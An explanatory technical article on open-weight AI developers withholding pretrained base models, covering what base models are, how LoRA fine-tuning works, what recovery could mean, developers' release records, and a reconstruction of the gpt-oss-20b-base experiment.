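# Releasing only post-trained checkpoints while withholding the pretrained base model

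## What a base model is and what it means to recover one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two broad phases. Pretraining, on trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or a reasoner that works through a problem before answering. Developers can publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from after pretraining, after post-training, or both.

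Some developers publish only the post-trained weights and withhold the base model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, and within two weeks an outside researcher had fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model into gpt-oss-20b-base, which behaves much like a base model. Whether this counts as recovering the base model depends on what "base model" and "recovering" mean.

### From raw text to assistant

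Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of training. They first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of positions, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the conventions of forum threads, because all of these help it predict the next token.

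Mid-training came next, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. A final stage of 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger of the two models) extended the length of document the model could handle. The resulting checkpoint is Olmo 3 Base. This follows the usual convention, in which "base model" means the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, including mid-training.

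The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then went through the three standard kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, as Sebastian Raschka's website explains, but training now raises the probability of the tokens in a suitable reply. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the result.

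Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The larger Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining, together with mid-training and the long-document stage, took about 47 of those days and post-training took about nine, although the team later ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs.

### One prompt, two kinds of model

A base model given only the text "What is the capital of France?" continues it like a page where that sentence might appear. It may repeat the question, add another, or carry on in the style of a website. If the text is instead "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", "Paris" is a very likely continuation, and the model looks as if it is answering.

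In a thread called *Beginner question* on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish many open-weight models, a user described asking Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta, for the capital of Germany. The model repeated the question, listed Columbus (Georgia), Atlanta, New York and Denver as options, and marked Columbus as correct. The user objected that the model should surely know the capital. The fact may well have been in its weights. A badly made quiz is a plausible continuation of a question on the web, so the output is little evidence either way. A prompt that gave the question followed by a slot for the answer would have been a fairer test.

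Given the France question, a post-trained model outputs that the capital is Paris and stops. The chat software has wrapped the question in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After post-training, the most likely text at the start of the assistant's turn is a direct answer, followed by the token that closes the turn. The model still computes a probability for each possible next token, but post-training has changed those probabilities.

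A little training can change how a base model behaves. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes models that began to follow general instructions after training on responses without the instructions, or only on poetry. If such narrow training can turn a text predictor into something like an assistant, it is reasonable to ask how much training it would take to turn it back.

### Measuring prediction: log loss

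The usual measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text is log loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every actual token would score zero.

Suppose a web page contains "The capital of France" followed by the tokens "is", "Paris" and a comma, and a base model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 (all probabilities here are invented). The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, and their average, the log loss, is 0.768. The exponential of the log loss, called perplexity, is 2.15, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Suppose the post-trained version gives 0.5, 0.9 and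 0.05, because assistants tend to end that sentence with a full stop. Its log loss is 1.265 and its perplexity is 3.54, so it predicts the page worse than the base model even though it gives "Paris" a higher probability.

Per-token figures are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, as a base model and its descendant normally do. To compare models across families, Ettinger and colleagues instead divide the total by the number of bytes in the text.

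### Changing a model cheaply: LoRA

Full fine-tuning of a large model changes every weight and needs a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common cheap substitute, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft. A layer of the network multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

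$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than both $d$ and $k$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them back to full width. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

The gpt-oss models work internally with vectors of 2,880 numbers, so a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix is a natural example. It has 8,294,400 entries, while a rank-16 correction to it has $2 \times 2{,}880 \times 16 = 92{,}160$, about 1.1% as many. Hu and colleagues used low-rank corrections to retrain GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, and cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, at rank 4, the file of changes was about 35 megabytes. These savings make it possible for one person to retrain a large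 model on rented hardware.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change needed to adapt a model to a new task has low rank, although the weights themselves may not. Even if this is true, a rank-16 update that makes a post-trained model produce web text again does not show that post-training was a rank-16 edit, or that the update has undone it. Many different updates lead to similar output, and there is no particular reason for one learned from web pages to be the negative of the change that instruction data and reinforcement learning made to the weights.

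Someone who has merged a known $BA$ into the weights can subtract it to recover $W_0$, as Hu and colleagues point out. An outsider with only the finished model can't do this, because they have the sum but neither of its terms.

### Three meanings of "recover"

**Weight recovery** means obtaining every parameter of the developer's base checkpoint, up to rounding. Nobody outside the developer can confirm that the parameters match without a copy of that checkpoint, or at least a published fingerprint of the file.

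**Distribution recovery** asks for a model that gives text about the same probabilities as the base model did, whatever its weights. The two can come apart completely. If one reorders the internal units of a layer and reorders the connections into the next layer to match, the weight file looks quite different and every output stays the same. A strict test would compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model and the recovered one,

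$$D = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sum_{v} p_{\text{base}}(v \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid c)}{p_{\text{rec}}(v \mid c)}\right],$$

where $c$ ranges over contexts drawn from ordinary text and $v$ over possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two models agree on all those contexts. In practice one would accept a small value, and how small is a judgment call.

This formula requires $p_{\text{base}}$, which the developer has withheld. A researcher without it can still measure log loss on web text, but two models can have the same average loss while making different errors. The strict test can therefore be run only on models whose base is public, and any conclusion about a withheld base has to be drawn by analogy with those models.

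**Capability recovery** is narrower still. It means regaining one specific ability of the base model, such as reciting a memorised passage. It succeeds if the recovered model scores about as well on that task as the base model did, and if the recovery training did not simply teach that ability anew. For example, reciting a poem does not count as recovery if the poem was in the fine-tuning data.

The capability someone wants to recover may be an ordinary one, such as solving a task at least once in many tries. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models, running each up to 128 times on each task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B did better than the base version with a single try. With 128 tries, however, the base version failed every attempt on 12.4% of the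 tasks, and the post-trained version on 44.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models got a simple system prompt and a more forgiving parser for their actions, although the same help made the post-trained models worse. Someone could perhaps recover this ability with a model whose probabilities on ordinary web text are far from the original base model's.

Recovering a base model's exact weights also recovers its full output distribution, and with it every capability. The reverse does not hold, since a model can match the base model's capabilities without matching its distribution, and matching the distribution does not require the same weights. For gpt-oss, someone who cites fluent web-style text as proof that the base model is out and someone who says OpenAI's base weights are still secret can therefore both be right, because they mean different things by recovering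 the model.

### A hard case: Qwen3.5-9B-Base

Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes it harder to treat "the base model" as a definite thing. On the model card, Qwen describes it as the "pre-trained only" model, meant for fine-tuning and research and not for direct interaction. Qwen also says it trained the control tokens of the chat template, including those that open and close a turn, so that people can fine-tune with LoRA using the official template without also retraining the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). Yet the card lists the model's "Training Stage" as "Pre-training & Post-training".

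That entry may be a leftover from the card of the post-trained sibling, but the remark about control tokens looks deliberate. A token's input vector is trained only on text that contains the token, so the model was very probably trained on text with chat markers before this checkpoint. The card doesn't specify how much of this text there was or whether it consisted of assistant conversations.

On a Qwen model's discussion page, a user who wanted a clean starting point for an independent post-training pipeline asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, or mid-training on chat, instruction, tool-use or reasoning data. The user said a high-level answer would be enough, but Qwen had not replied as of 28 July 2026. In another thread on the same model, an unnamed commenter claimed, without giving evidence, that the Qwen3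 and Qwen3.5 bases had both been mid-trained on assistant-style data and lean strongly towards assistant behaviour.

The models' behaviour offers some evidence of whether they saw assistant data in pretraining. When Oh and colleagues served eight base models with their chat templates, six scored zero on a tool-calling test, while the two Qwen3.5 bases already produced tool calls that software could parse. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from the previous generation, responds to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. This doesn't show that the older model never saw assistant data, because unfamiliar chat markers are enough to explain gibberish, and a model can learn to answer questions without any markers. In the tests reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the Qwen2.5 bases, a generation older again, answered 100% of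 questions with no template, whereas Llama and DeepSeek bases answered more often with one.

Ettinger and colleagues show how assistant data can enter a base model without leaving chat markers behind. When they included instruction data with special chat tokens in mid-training, the resulting model kept emitting those tokens. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. They removed the template and the tokens but kept the instruction data, with line breaks between the messages. In the final mid-training mix, instruction data makes up about 6% of the tokens and written-out reasoning about 8%. Developers have an incentive to include such data because it can improve the base model before any post-training. In a comparison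 on an intermediate mix, adding both kinds of data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its math score from 43.1 to 48.7.

Other developers do the same. Over the three mid-training stages of *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and web search, replayed pretraining data falls from 13% of the mix to 9%, and the mix includes question-and-answer, reasoning and instruction data. NVIDIA distributes the dataset Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes as material in the style of supervised fine-tuning, meant for blending into pretraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) finds no agreed definition of "mid-training", a term it traces to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description, where it reportedly originated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining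 and more than post-training.

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate reasoning in base models, supports a sharp distinction between pretraining and post-training. It acknowledges that instruction data gets into pretraining, but argues that pretraining does not deliberately exclude bad reasoning and wrong answers, while post-training selects for good ones. This seems right for a raw web crawl, but is less convincing for mid-training as Ettinger and colleagues practise it. For one of their datasets, they had OpenAI models write out reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and kept only the cases that a program verified as correct. This is the sort of selection that *Position* associates with post-training, but it happened before the base checkpoint.

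Where mid-training contains chat or reasoning data, the developer chooses which point on a continuum to call "the base model". Weight recovery still has an exact target, because a particular file exists. Distribution recovery has a less clear target. Recovery fine-tuning on web pages pulls a model towards plain web text. If the withheld base had already trained on billions of tokens of worked solutions and instructions, the result may resemble a checkpoint from before mid-training more than the one the developer kept. It could follow the France question with a list of other capitals when the real base model would have answered "Paris".

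## Which open-weight developers publish base models and which do not

Outsiders can investigate whether a "base" checkpoint is free of assistant data only if the developer publishes it. OpenAI published no base model for gpt-oss. Alibaba publishes base models for only some sizes of Qwen, and DeepSeek has published the base version of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

### gpt-oss and GPT-2

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

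OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are both mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token, so most of the model's parameters are not used for any given token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, with 128 experts in each of its 36 layers, and uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token. The smaller has 20.9 billion, with 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and uses 3.6 billion.

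OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on trillions of tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, much as it had done for its commercial reasoning model o4-mini. It published the post-trained weights for both models but neither base checkpoint.

OpenAI also published most of the weights in rounded form. It post-trained the models with the expert weights in a format called MXFP4, and the layers that contain the experts hold 98% of the larger model's parameters and 91% of the smaller one's. MXFP4 stores each number in 4 bits and adds one 8-bit scale for every block of 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Developers more commonly publish weights at 16 bits. The larger model's file is 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single 80 GB GPU, but it would be about 218 GiB at 16 bits throughout. The rounding reduces the memory needed to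 run the models and also makes the original weights harder to recover.

In its announcement, OpenAI called the models "entirely customizable" and recommended them to developers who want to fine-tune. It described its data filtering and its tests of malicious fine-tuning at some length, but did not mention a base model or explain why it wasn't releasing one. The Apache 2.0 licence didn't require it to do either, because the licence covers the files a developer chooses to distribute and creates no duty to publish earlier versions.

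OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 as a base model and had no assistant version to release in its place. It released the model in stages over nine months, smallest version first, and said publicly that it was worried about misuse of the largest. OpenAI later released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day but withheld their base models.

### Qwen, size by size

Alibaba's Qwen team releases each model in many sizes and publishes base models for only some of them, so its record is more informative than OpenAI's single release. In Qwen's naming, 30B-A3B means a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters, 3 billion of which are active on each token. A name with one number, such as 32B, means a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

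Qwen released Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025 but withheld the base models for two of them, the 32B and the 235B-A22B. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, first wrote in Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) that base models had come out alongside the post-trained ones. He corrected this on 4 May and called the omission surprising. That a specialist missed it for several days suggests Qwen drew little attention to it.

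Qwen released the Qwen3.5 397B-A17B on 16 February 2026, the medium 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B on 24 February, and the small 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B on 2 March. Qwen describes the 397B-A17B as a post-trained model. Of the three medium models, VentureBeat and *Qwen3.5 Medium Models* (Marie, 2026) both reported a base model only for the 35B-A3B. A launch notice for the four small models, on Qwen developer Binyuan Hui's Product Hunt page, also mentions base versions.

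*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a later project by the Qwen team, supports this reading for the 27B. It is a set of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. The team trained them on seven Qwen models, using the base version of six and the post-trained version of Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen presumably has the 27B base in-house, but a sparse autoencoder is of little use to someone who can't download the model it describes, so the most likely explanation is that the base wasn't public.

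Total size doesn't quite explain which base models Qwen publishes, although it appears to favor releasing the smaller ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a public base, but the slightly larger Qwen3-32B does not. In the next generation, the 35B-A3B has one, while the smaller 27B does not.

The number of active parameters fits Qwen's release pattern better. In Qwen3, every model with a public base uses 14 billion parameters or fewer per token, while the two models without one use 22 and 32 billion. In Qwen3.5, the models with a public base use at most 9 billion, and those without one use 10, 17 and 27 billion. Training compute per token is roughly proportional to active parameters, so on this reading Qwen withheld the bases that were most expensive to train.

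Sixteen models from one team are weak evidence for a rule, and Qwen's next releases don't follow it. The Qwen3.6 collection, released in April 2026, held only post-trained versions of a 27B model and a 35B-A3B model, the latter with just 3 billion active parameters. Qwen3.6 came out two months after the Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes, and Qwen may have left out the bases because it post-trained the same checkpoints again. If so, the base of the newer 35B-A3B is already public under the Qwen3.5 name. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether this happened.

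Qwen released Qwen3.8 in August 2026 as a post-trained model and did not mention a base model on the model card. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and is the first open release of what Qwen calls a Max-class model, its top commercial tier.

### DeepSeek and the wider record

A model's size does not technically prevent its developer from publishing the base. In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 series with two models, Flash (284 billion parameters, 13 billion active) and Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active), along with a base version of each. The weights are under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. V4 Pro has well over the number of active parameters at which Qwen stopped publishing base models.

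DeepSeek also published its base models at higher precision than the finished models. The bases use mostly 8-bit numbers, while the finished versions store their expert weights in 4 bits. As a result, DeepSeek's collection page lists V4-Pro-Base with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Pro with 862 billion, although both have the same number. Hugging Face's counter presumably counts two packed 4-bit numbers as one.

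DeepSeek released the base model for V4 Pro, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun its measurements. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, DeepSeek reports 55.2% for V4-Pro-Base and 45.0% for the post-trained V4 Pro when it answers without reasoning first. The gap may not reflect knowledge lost in post-training, because the base model saw 25 worked examples before each question. Outsiders can check by testing both models under the same conditions. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen3-235B-A22B, because Qwen published benchmark scores for its base model but not the model itself.

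Olmo 3 and Google's Gemma 4 31B also have public base models. Ministral 3, a set of small models from the French company Mistral, is on Hugging Face in base, instruct and reasoning variants.

| Release | Date | Sizes with a public base | Sizes with no base announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B | 32B, 235B-A22B | Interconnects |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | none | 20b, 120b | OpenAI |
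| Olmo 3 | 2025 | both sizes | none | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 | 2025 | base variants in the collection | none known | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.5 | February–March 2026 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 35B-A3B | 27B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | Qwen, VentureBeat, Product Hunt |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31B | other sizes not compared here | Oh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2026 | none | 27B, 35B-A3B | Qwen |
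| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | April 2026 | Flash (284B-A13B), Pro (1.6T-A49B) | none | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | none | 2.4T-A95B | Qwen |

The developers in the table follow three different policies. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute publish the base model alongside the post-trained one, even for their largest models. Qwen published base models for its smaller models but has recently published none. OpenAI withheld the base model even for gpt-oss-20b, which activates fewer parameters per token than several Qwen models with published bases.

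### Stated reasons and guesses

Developers more readily explain why they publish a base model than why they withhold one. Qwen's model card for the 9B base, for example, lists intended uses that include experiments with in-context learning (teaching a model a task through examples in the prompt). VentureBeat reported that Alibaba released the 35B-A3B base "to support the research community", but that is the journalist's wording and may not be Qwen's.

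There is almost no information about the missing base models. On the Qwen discussion page for the 235B-A22B, a user pointed out that Qwen had reported benchmark results for a base model nobody could download. The user asked for both missing checkpoints so that others could reproduce the results, check scaling laws (the regular improvement in performance with size), and fine-tune for tasks far from math and code, such as writing novels. The only reply, "Patience, young Padawan", came from an unidentified account.

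Competition is probably the best guess for why Qwen withheld two of its Qwen3 bases. A rival that obtains a strong base can skip the most expensive phase of training and apply its own post-training. Lambert reports that Qwen put only the 235B-A22B and the 32B through its full post-training sequence, and taught the smaller Qwen3 models mainly from the outputs of larger ones. The two bases it withheld are the ones behind those two flagships. Qwen also reserves other features for paying customers. Only the hosted version of Qwen3.8 can accept images or answer without reasoning first.

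Lambert's own view of the market weakens this argument somewhat. He notes that the leading base models score about the same and that post-training is now what distinguishes developers. If so, DeepSeek or Meta would gain little from Qwen's base model, though a smaller company with no large base model of its own would still gain a great deal.

Fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs, explains much less. Anyone who downloads the finished model can generate as many outputs as they can pay for, whether or not the base is published. But if a developer publishes both checkpoints, a rival can subtract one set of weights from the other to get the net change that post-training made. A developer that regards its post-training as its main advantage might care about this, though DeepSeek evidently doesn't care enough to stop publishing both.

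Safety is one possible reason to withhold base models, because they have had no training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI wrote on its gpt-oss model card that attackers could fine-tune an open model to get past its refusals, but that risk applies to the finished models it published. Legal exposure is another possible reason, if base models recite copyrighted text more readily. But that alone would also give Qwen a reason to withhold the 9B base, unless the company thinks larger models recite so much more that the risk is different.

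Lack of demand may matter more than any of these for very large models. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed about 11,400 downloads of V4-Pro-Base and 2.97 million of V4-Pro, a ratio of 1 to 260. For Flash the ratio was about 1 to 145. The Qwen3.5-9B base, which a hobbyist can fine-tune on modest hardware, had 430,144 downloads in a month. Automated systems inflate such counts, but they probably don't account for a difference this large. A developer deciding what to document and support could reasonably conclude that few people would use a trillion-parameter base. Uploading one more file takes little effort, though, so low demand explains neglect better than it explains a deliberate decision to withhold.

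### How openness indexes count base weights

The European Open Source AI Index, which has support from the Dutch Research Council, rates the openness of each model on 14 points. It has separate items for the base model's weights, the "end user" model's weights, and the training data of each. In principle, a reader could see at a glance that gpt-oss has public end-user weights but no public base weights.

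The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry doesn't distinguish a base model from the post-trained one. The items for base-model and end-user-model weights have the same note, that the weights are available under Apache 2.0, and link to the same Hugging Face repository, which contains the post-trained gpt-oss-120b. This could result from the index's rule that the base entry copies the end-user entry where the distinction between the two is "not applicable".

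The rule makes sense for a model with only one training stage, such as GPT-2. It fits gpt-oss poorly because OpenAI describes pretraining and post-training as separate stages and published only the post-trained model. A blank or negative entry for base weights would be more accurate, since a reader who trusts the current entry would think the base model was available.

Developers can also publish base weights without explaining how they made them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) is an October 2026 audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covering 41 releases from 17 model families. It uses 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project. The criteria cover, for example, where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, what share each subject or language makes up, and how much computing the training took.

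The 27 releases that offered weights but limited access to data and code met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average, and none met more than 10. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.07. Part of that gap arises because access to data and code helps determine both the grouping and the score. In the first group, 23 releases included the size of the training corpus, but none included its breakdown by subject. So the documentation for most public base models doesn't show how much of the corpus was instruction data or worked reasoning, which is what the user asking about Qwen3.5-9B-Base wanted to know.

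Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek has kept publishing its base models while disclosing less and less about how it trained them. Its first three entries each scored 6, followed by 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. The Olmo family's score rose from 15 to 17 and stayed there.

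gpt-oss is not among the 41. The audit excludes instruction-tuned models unless their documentation describes a distinct base-model release, which is probably the reason. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses the scores to compare developers: one that publishes a poorly documented base gets a low mark, while one that publishes no base gets no mark at all.

The scores are fairly coarse. Each criterion is all-or-nothing, so a partial answer gets no credit. ChatGPT made the first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every decision. The second reviewer could see the earlier judgments, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree. A lower score for a newer model means only that its documents met fewer criteria. DeepSeek, for example, may have prepared the data for V4 much as it did for V3 without documenting it again.

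## The gpt-oss-20b-base experiment

Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base in August 2025. He made it by briefly training gpt-oss-20b on web pages, without a chat template, until it continued text instead of answering it.

### gpt-oss without its chat template

OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss on its own chat template, harmony, which marks the turns and has separate "channels" for the model's reasoning and the answer meant for the user. Web pages don't contain these markers, and OpenAI warns in its README that the models will not work correctly in any other format.

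An early user of both gpt-oss models reported that without the markers, the models responded to text that looked like a pretraining document with either gibberish or prose in the style of ChatGPT. The user called their probabilities on such text garbage and guessed, without running the test, that gpt-oss would have a higher log loss on the Pile, a standard collection of English text, than any earlier model. Even inside the harmony format, slight changes to the layout sometimes led to gibberish.

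*OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review from the same month, mentions reports that many people were misconfiguring the models, which may have made them look worse than they were. This could explain some of the complaints about gpt-oss as an assistant, but not the results on plain text, where the template was deliberately left out.

The same early user predicted that gpt-oss would be hard to fine-tune. The user thought post-training, perhaps together with the rounding to 4 bits, had damaged the models' general abilities, and that further training would struggle to restore them. The user also found large gaps in the models' knowledge. When asked about a well-known blogger, gpt-oss-120b invented a career for him as a board-game reviewer. A little fine-tuning might recover a fact like this if it was in the weights and post-training had made it hard to reach, but fine-tuning on unrelated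 web pages would not help if OpenAI's pretraining data never contained it.

### The low-rank hypothesis

Morris first tried to prompt gpt-oss-20b into producing base-like text, but failed. According to VentureBeat (2025), he changed his approach after talking to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Morris began to treat the task as a small optimization problem. If the weights still held most of what the model learned in pretraining, a tiny low-rank update might be enough to turn the model back into a predictor of ordinary text.

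Writing $W$ for the released weights and $BA$ for a LoRA correction, the problem is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{FineWeb}}\left[-\sum_{t} \ln p_{W+BA}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right].$$

FineWeb is a public dataset of web pages, which *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes as 18.5 trillion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. The formula is the usual pretraining objective, except that training can only change $A$ and $B$.

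OpenAI's base model does not appear in this formula. With a large enough correction and enough training, the result would be a very good predictor of FineWeb, whatever OpenAI's base model was like. Calling this recovery therefore depends on keeping the correction small, so that the model can learn little that wasn't already in its weights.

### The training run

Morris published his settings on Hugging Face as jxm, in *gpt-oss-20b-base*. He applied rank-16 LoRA only to the MLP blocks, which contain the experts, in three of the model's 24 layers (7, 15 and 23). This gave him 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model. He trained for 1,500 steps on batches of 16 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens each. The text had no chat template, only a start-of-document token, because Morris wanted to match the original pretraining format as closely as he could. He wanted to re-enable free text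 generation without teaching the model anything new.

He also used a very low learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b with rank-16 LoRA, used a rate a hundred times higher to teach the model to negotiate. If Morris used Adam, the most common optimizer, each step moved a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so no entry of $A$ or $B$ could have moved much more than 0.003 over the whole run. That supports his view that the model wasn't learning much.

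After training, Morris added $BA$ to the weights so that people could download an ordinary standalone model. He released it under the MIT licence. It takes up about 39 GiB, compared with 12.8 GiB for OpenAI's rounded file, because he published every weight at 16 bits.

The number of trainable parameters doesn't fit the rest of his description. Each expert in gpt-oss-20b has one matrix that takes 2,880 numbers to 5,760 and another that takes 2,880 to 2,880. A rank-16 correction to both needs

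$$16 \times (2{,}880 + 5{,}760) + 16 \times (2{,}880 + 2{,}880) = 230{,}400$$

parameters. With 32 experts in each of three layers, the total is 22,118,400, a little over a third of the published number.

A different setup gives exactly the number Morris reports. Rank-32 corrections need 44,236,800 parameters for the experts in the three layers and another 15,925,248 for the attention matrices in all 24 layers, for a total of 60,162,048. An eight-digit match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Morris's count also looks reliable. He gives the original model's size as 20,974,919,232 parameters, and subtracting 60,162,048 leaves 20.91 billion, which is OpenAI's own figure. He probably copied both numbers from training software that had included the LoRA matrices in the model's total.

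So Morris probably changed more of the network than he described, and at twice the rank. This doesn't affect whether the method worked, but it weakens any claim that adjusting three layers is enough. Anyone can check by comparing the attention weights of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-20b-base, because OpenAI rounded only the expert weights to 4 bits. If the first layer's attention weights differ, the correction was not confined to three MLP blocks.

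### What the run cost

The run covered at most 1,500 × 16 = 24,000 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens each, or about 197 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of FineWeb. The true number is probably much lower. VentureBeat reports that Morris used around 20,000 documents, which suggests one document per sequence, and most web pages are far shorter than 8,192 tokens. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the run used only about 24 million.

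Morris told VentureBeat that training took four days on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. OpenAI spent 2.1 million H100-hours training gpt-oss-120b and "almost 10x fewer" on gpt-oss-20b, which implies a little over 210,000. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the GPU-hours are roughly comparable. By this measure, Morris used less than 0.4% of the computing used to train the original model. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, his run would have cost about $2,300, not counting his earlier failed attempts.

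Even this overstates how much computing the method needs. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 3.6 billion active parameters and 197 million tokens require about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An H200 can do nearly $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would need about three hours. Mixture-of-experts models rarely train that efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would take 30 GPU-hours, or $90 at the same price.

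The software probably caused most of the difference. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), published later that August, lists the lack of community support for training as a limitation of OpenAI's 4-bit checkpoint. Morris used Hugging Face's framework, which he said crashed often and supported only some training methods. He wrote his own code around it to save checkpoints frequently and skip any batch that might overload the GPUs' memory. These problems are temporary and unrelated to OpenAI's decision to withhold the base model.

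### What the model writes

Morris posted nine sample outputs on the model card. Given "What is the capital of France?", gpt-oss-20b-base continues with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru, the number of ounces in a pound and the author of *Harry Potter*, and answers none of them. It continues a greeting as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. It follows a question about the reader's favorite coding language with an invitation to reply in the comments, and then an advertisement for a web designer. After "google.com/", it produces a long string of tracking parameters.

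This is the behaviour one would expect from a base model, with no chain of thought and nothing that reads like an assistant. The samples also contain mistakes. A passage about the game *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?* calls the character "Caban Sandiego". Given the opening line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", the model gets the next two lines right, ends the fourth with "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe", and then makes up its own nonsense verse. Random sampling or gaps in the model's knowledge could explain these mistakes, but nine samples are too few to tell which.

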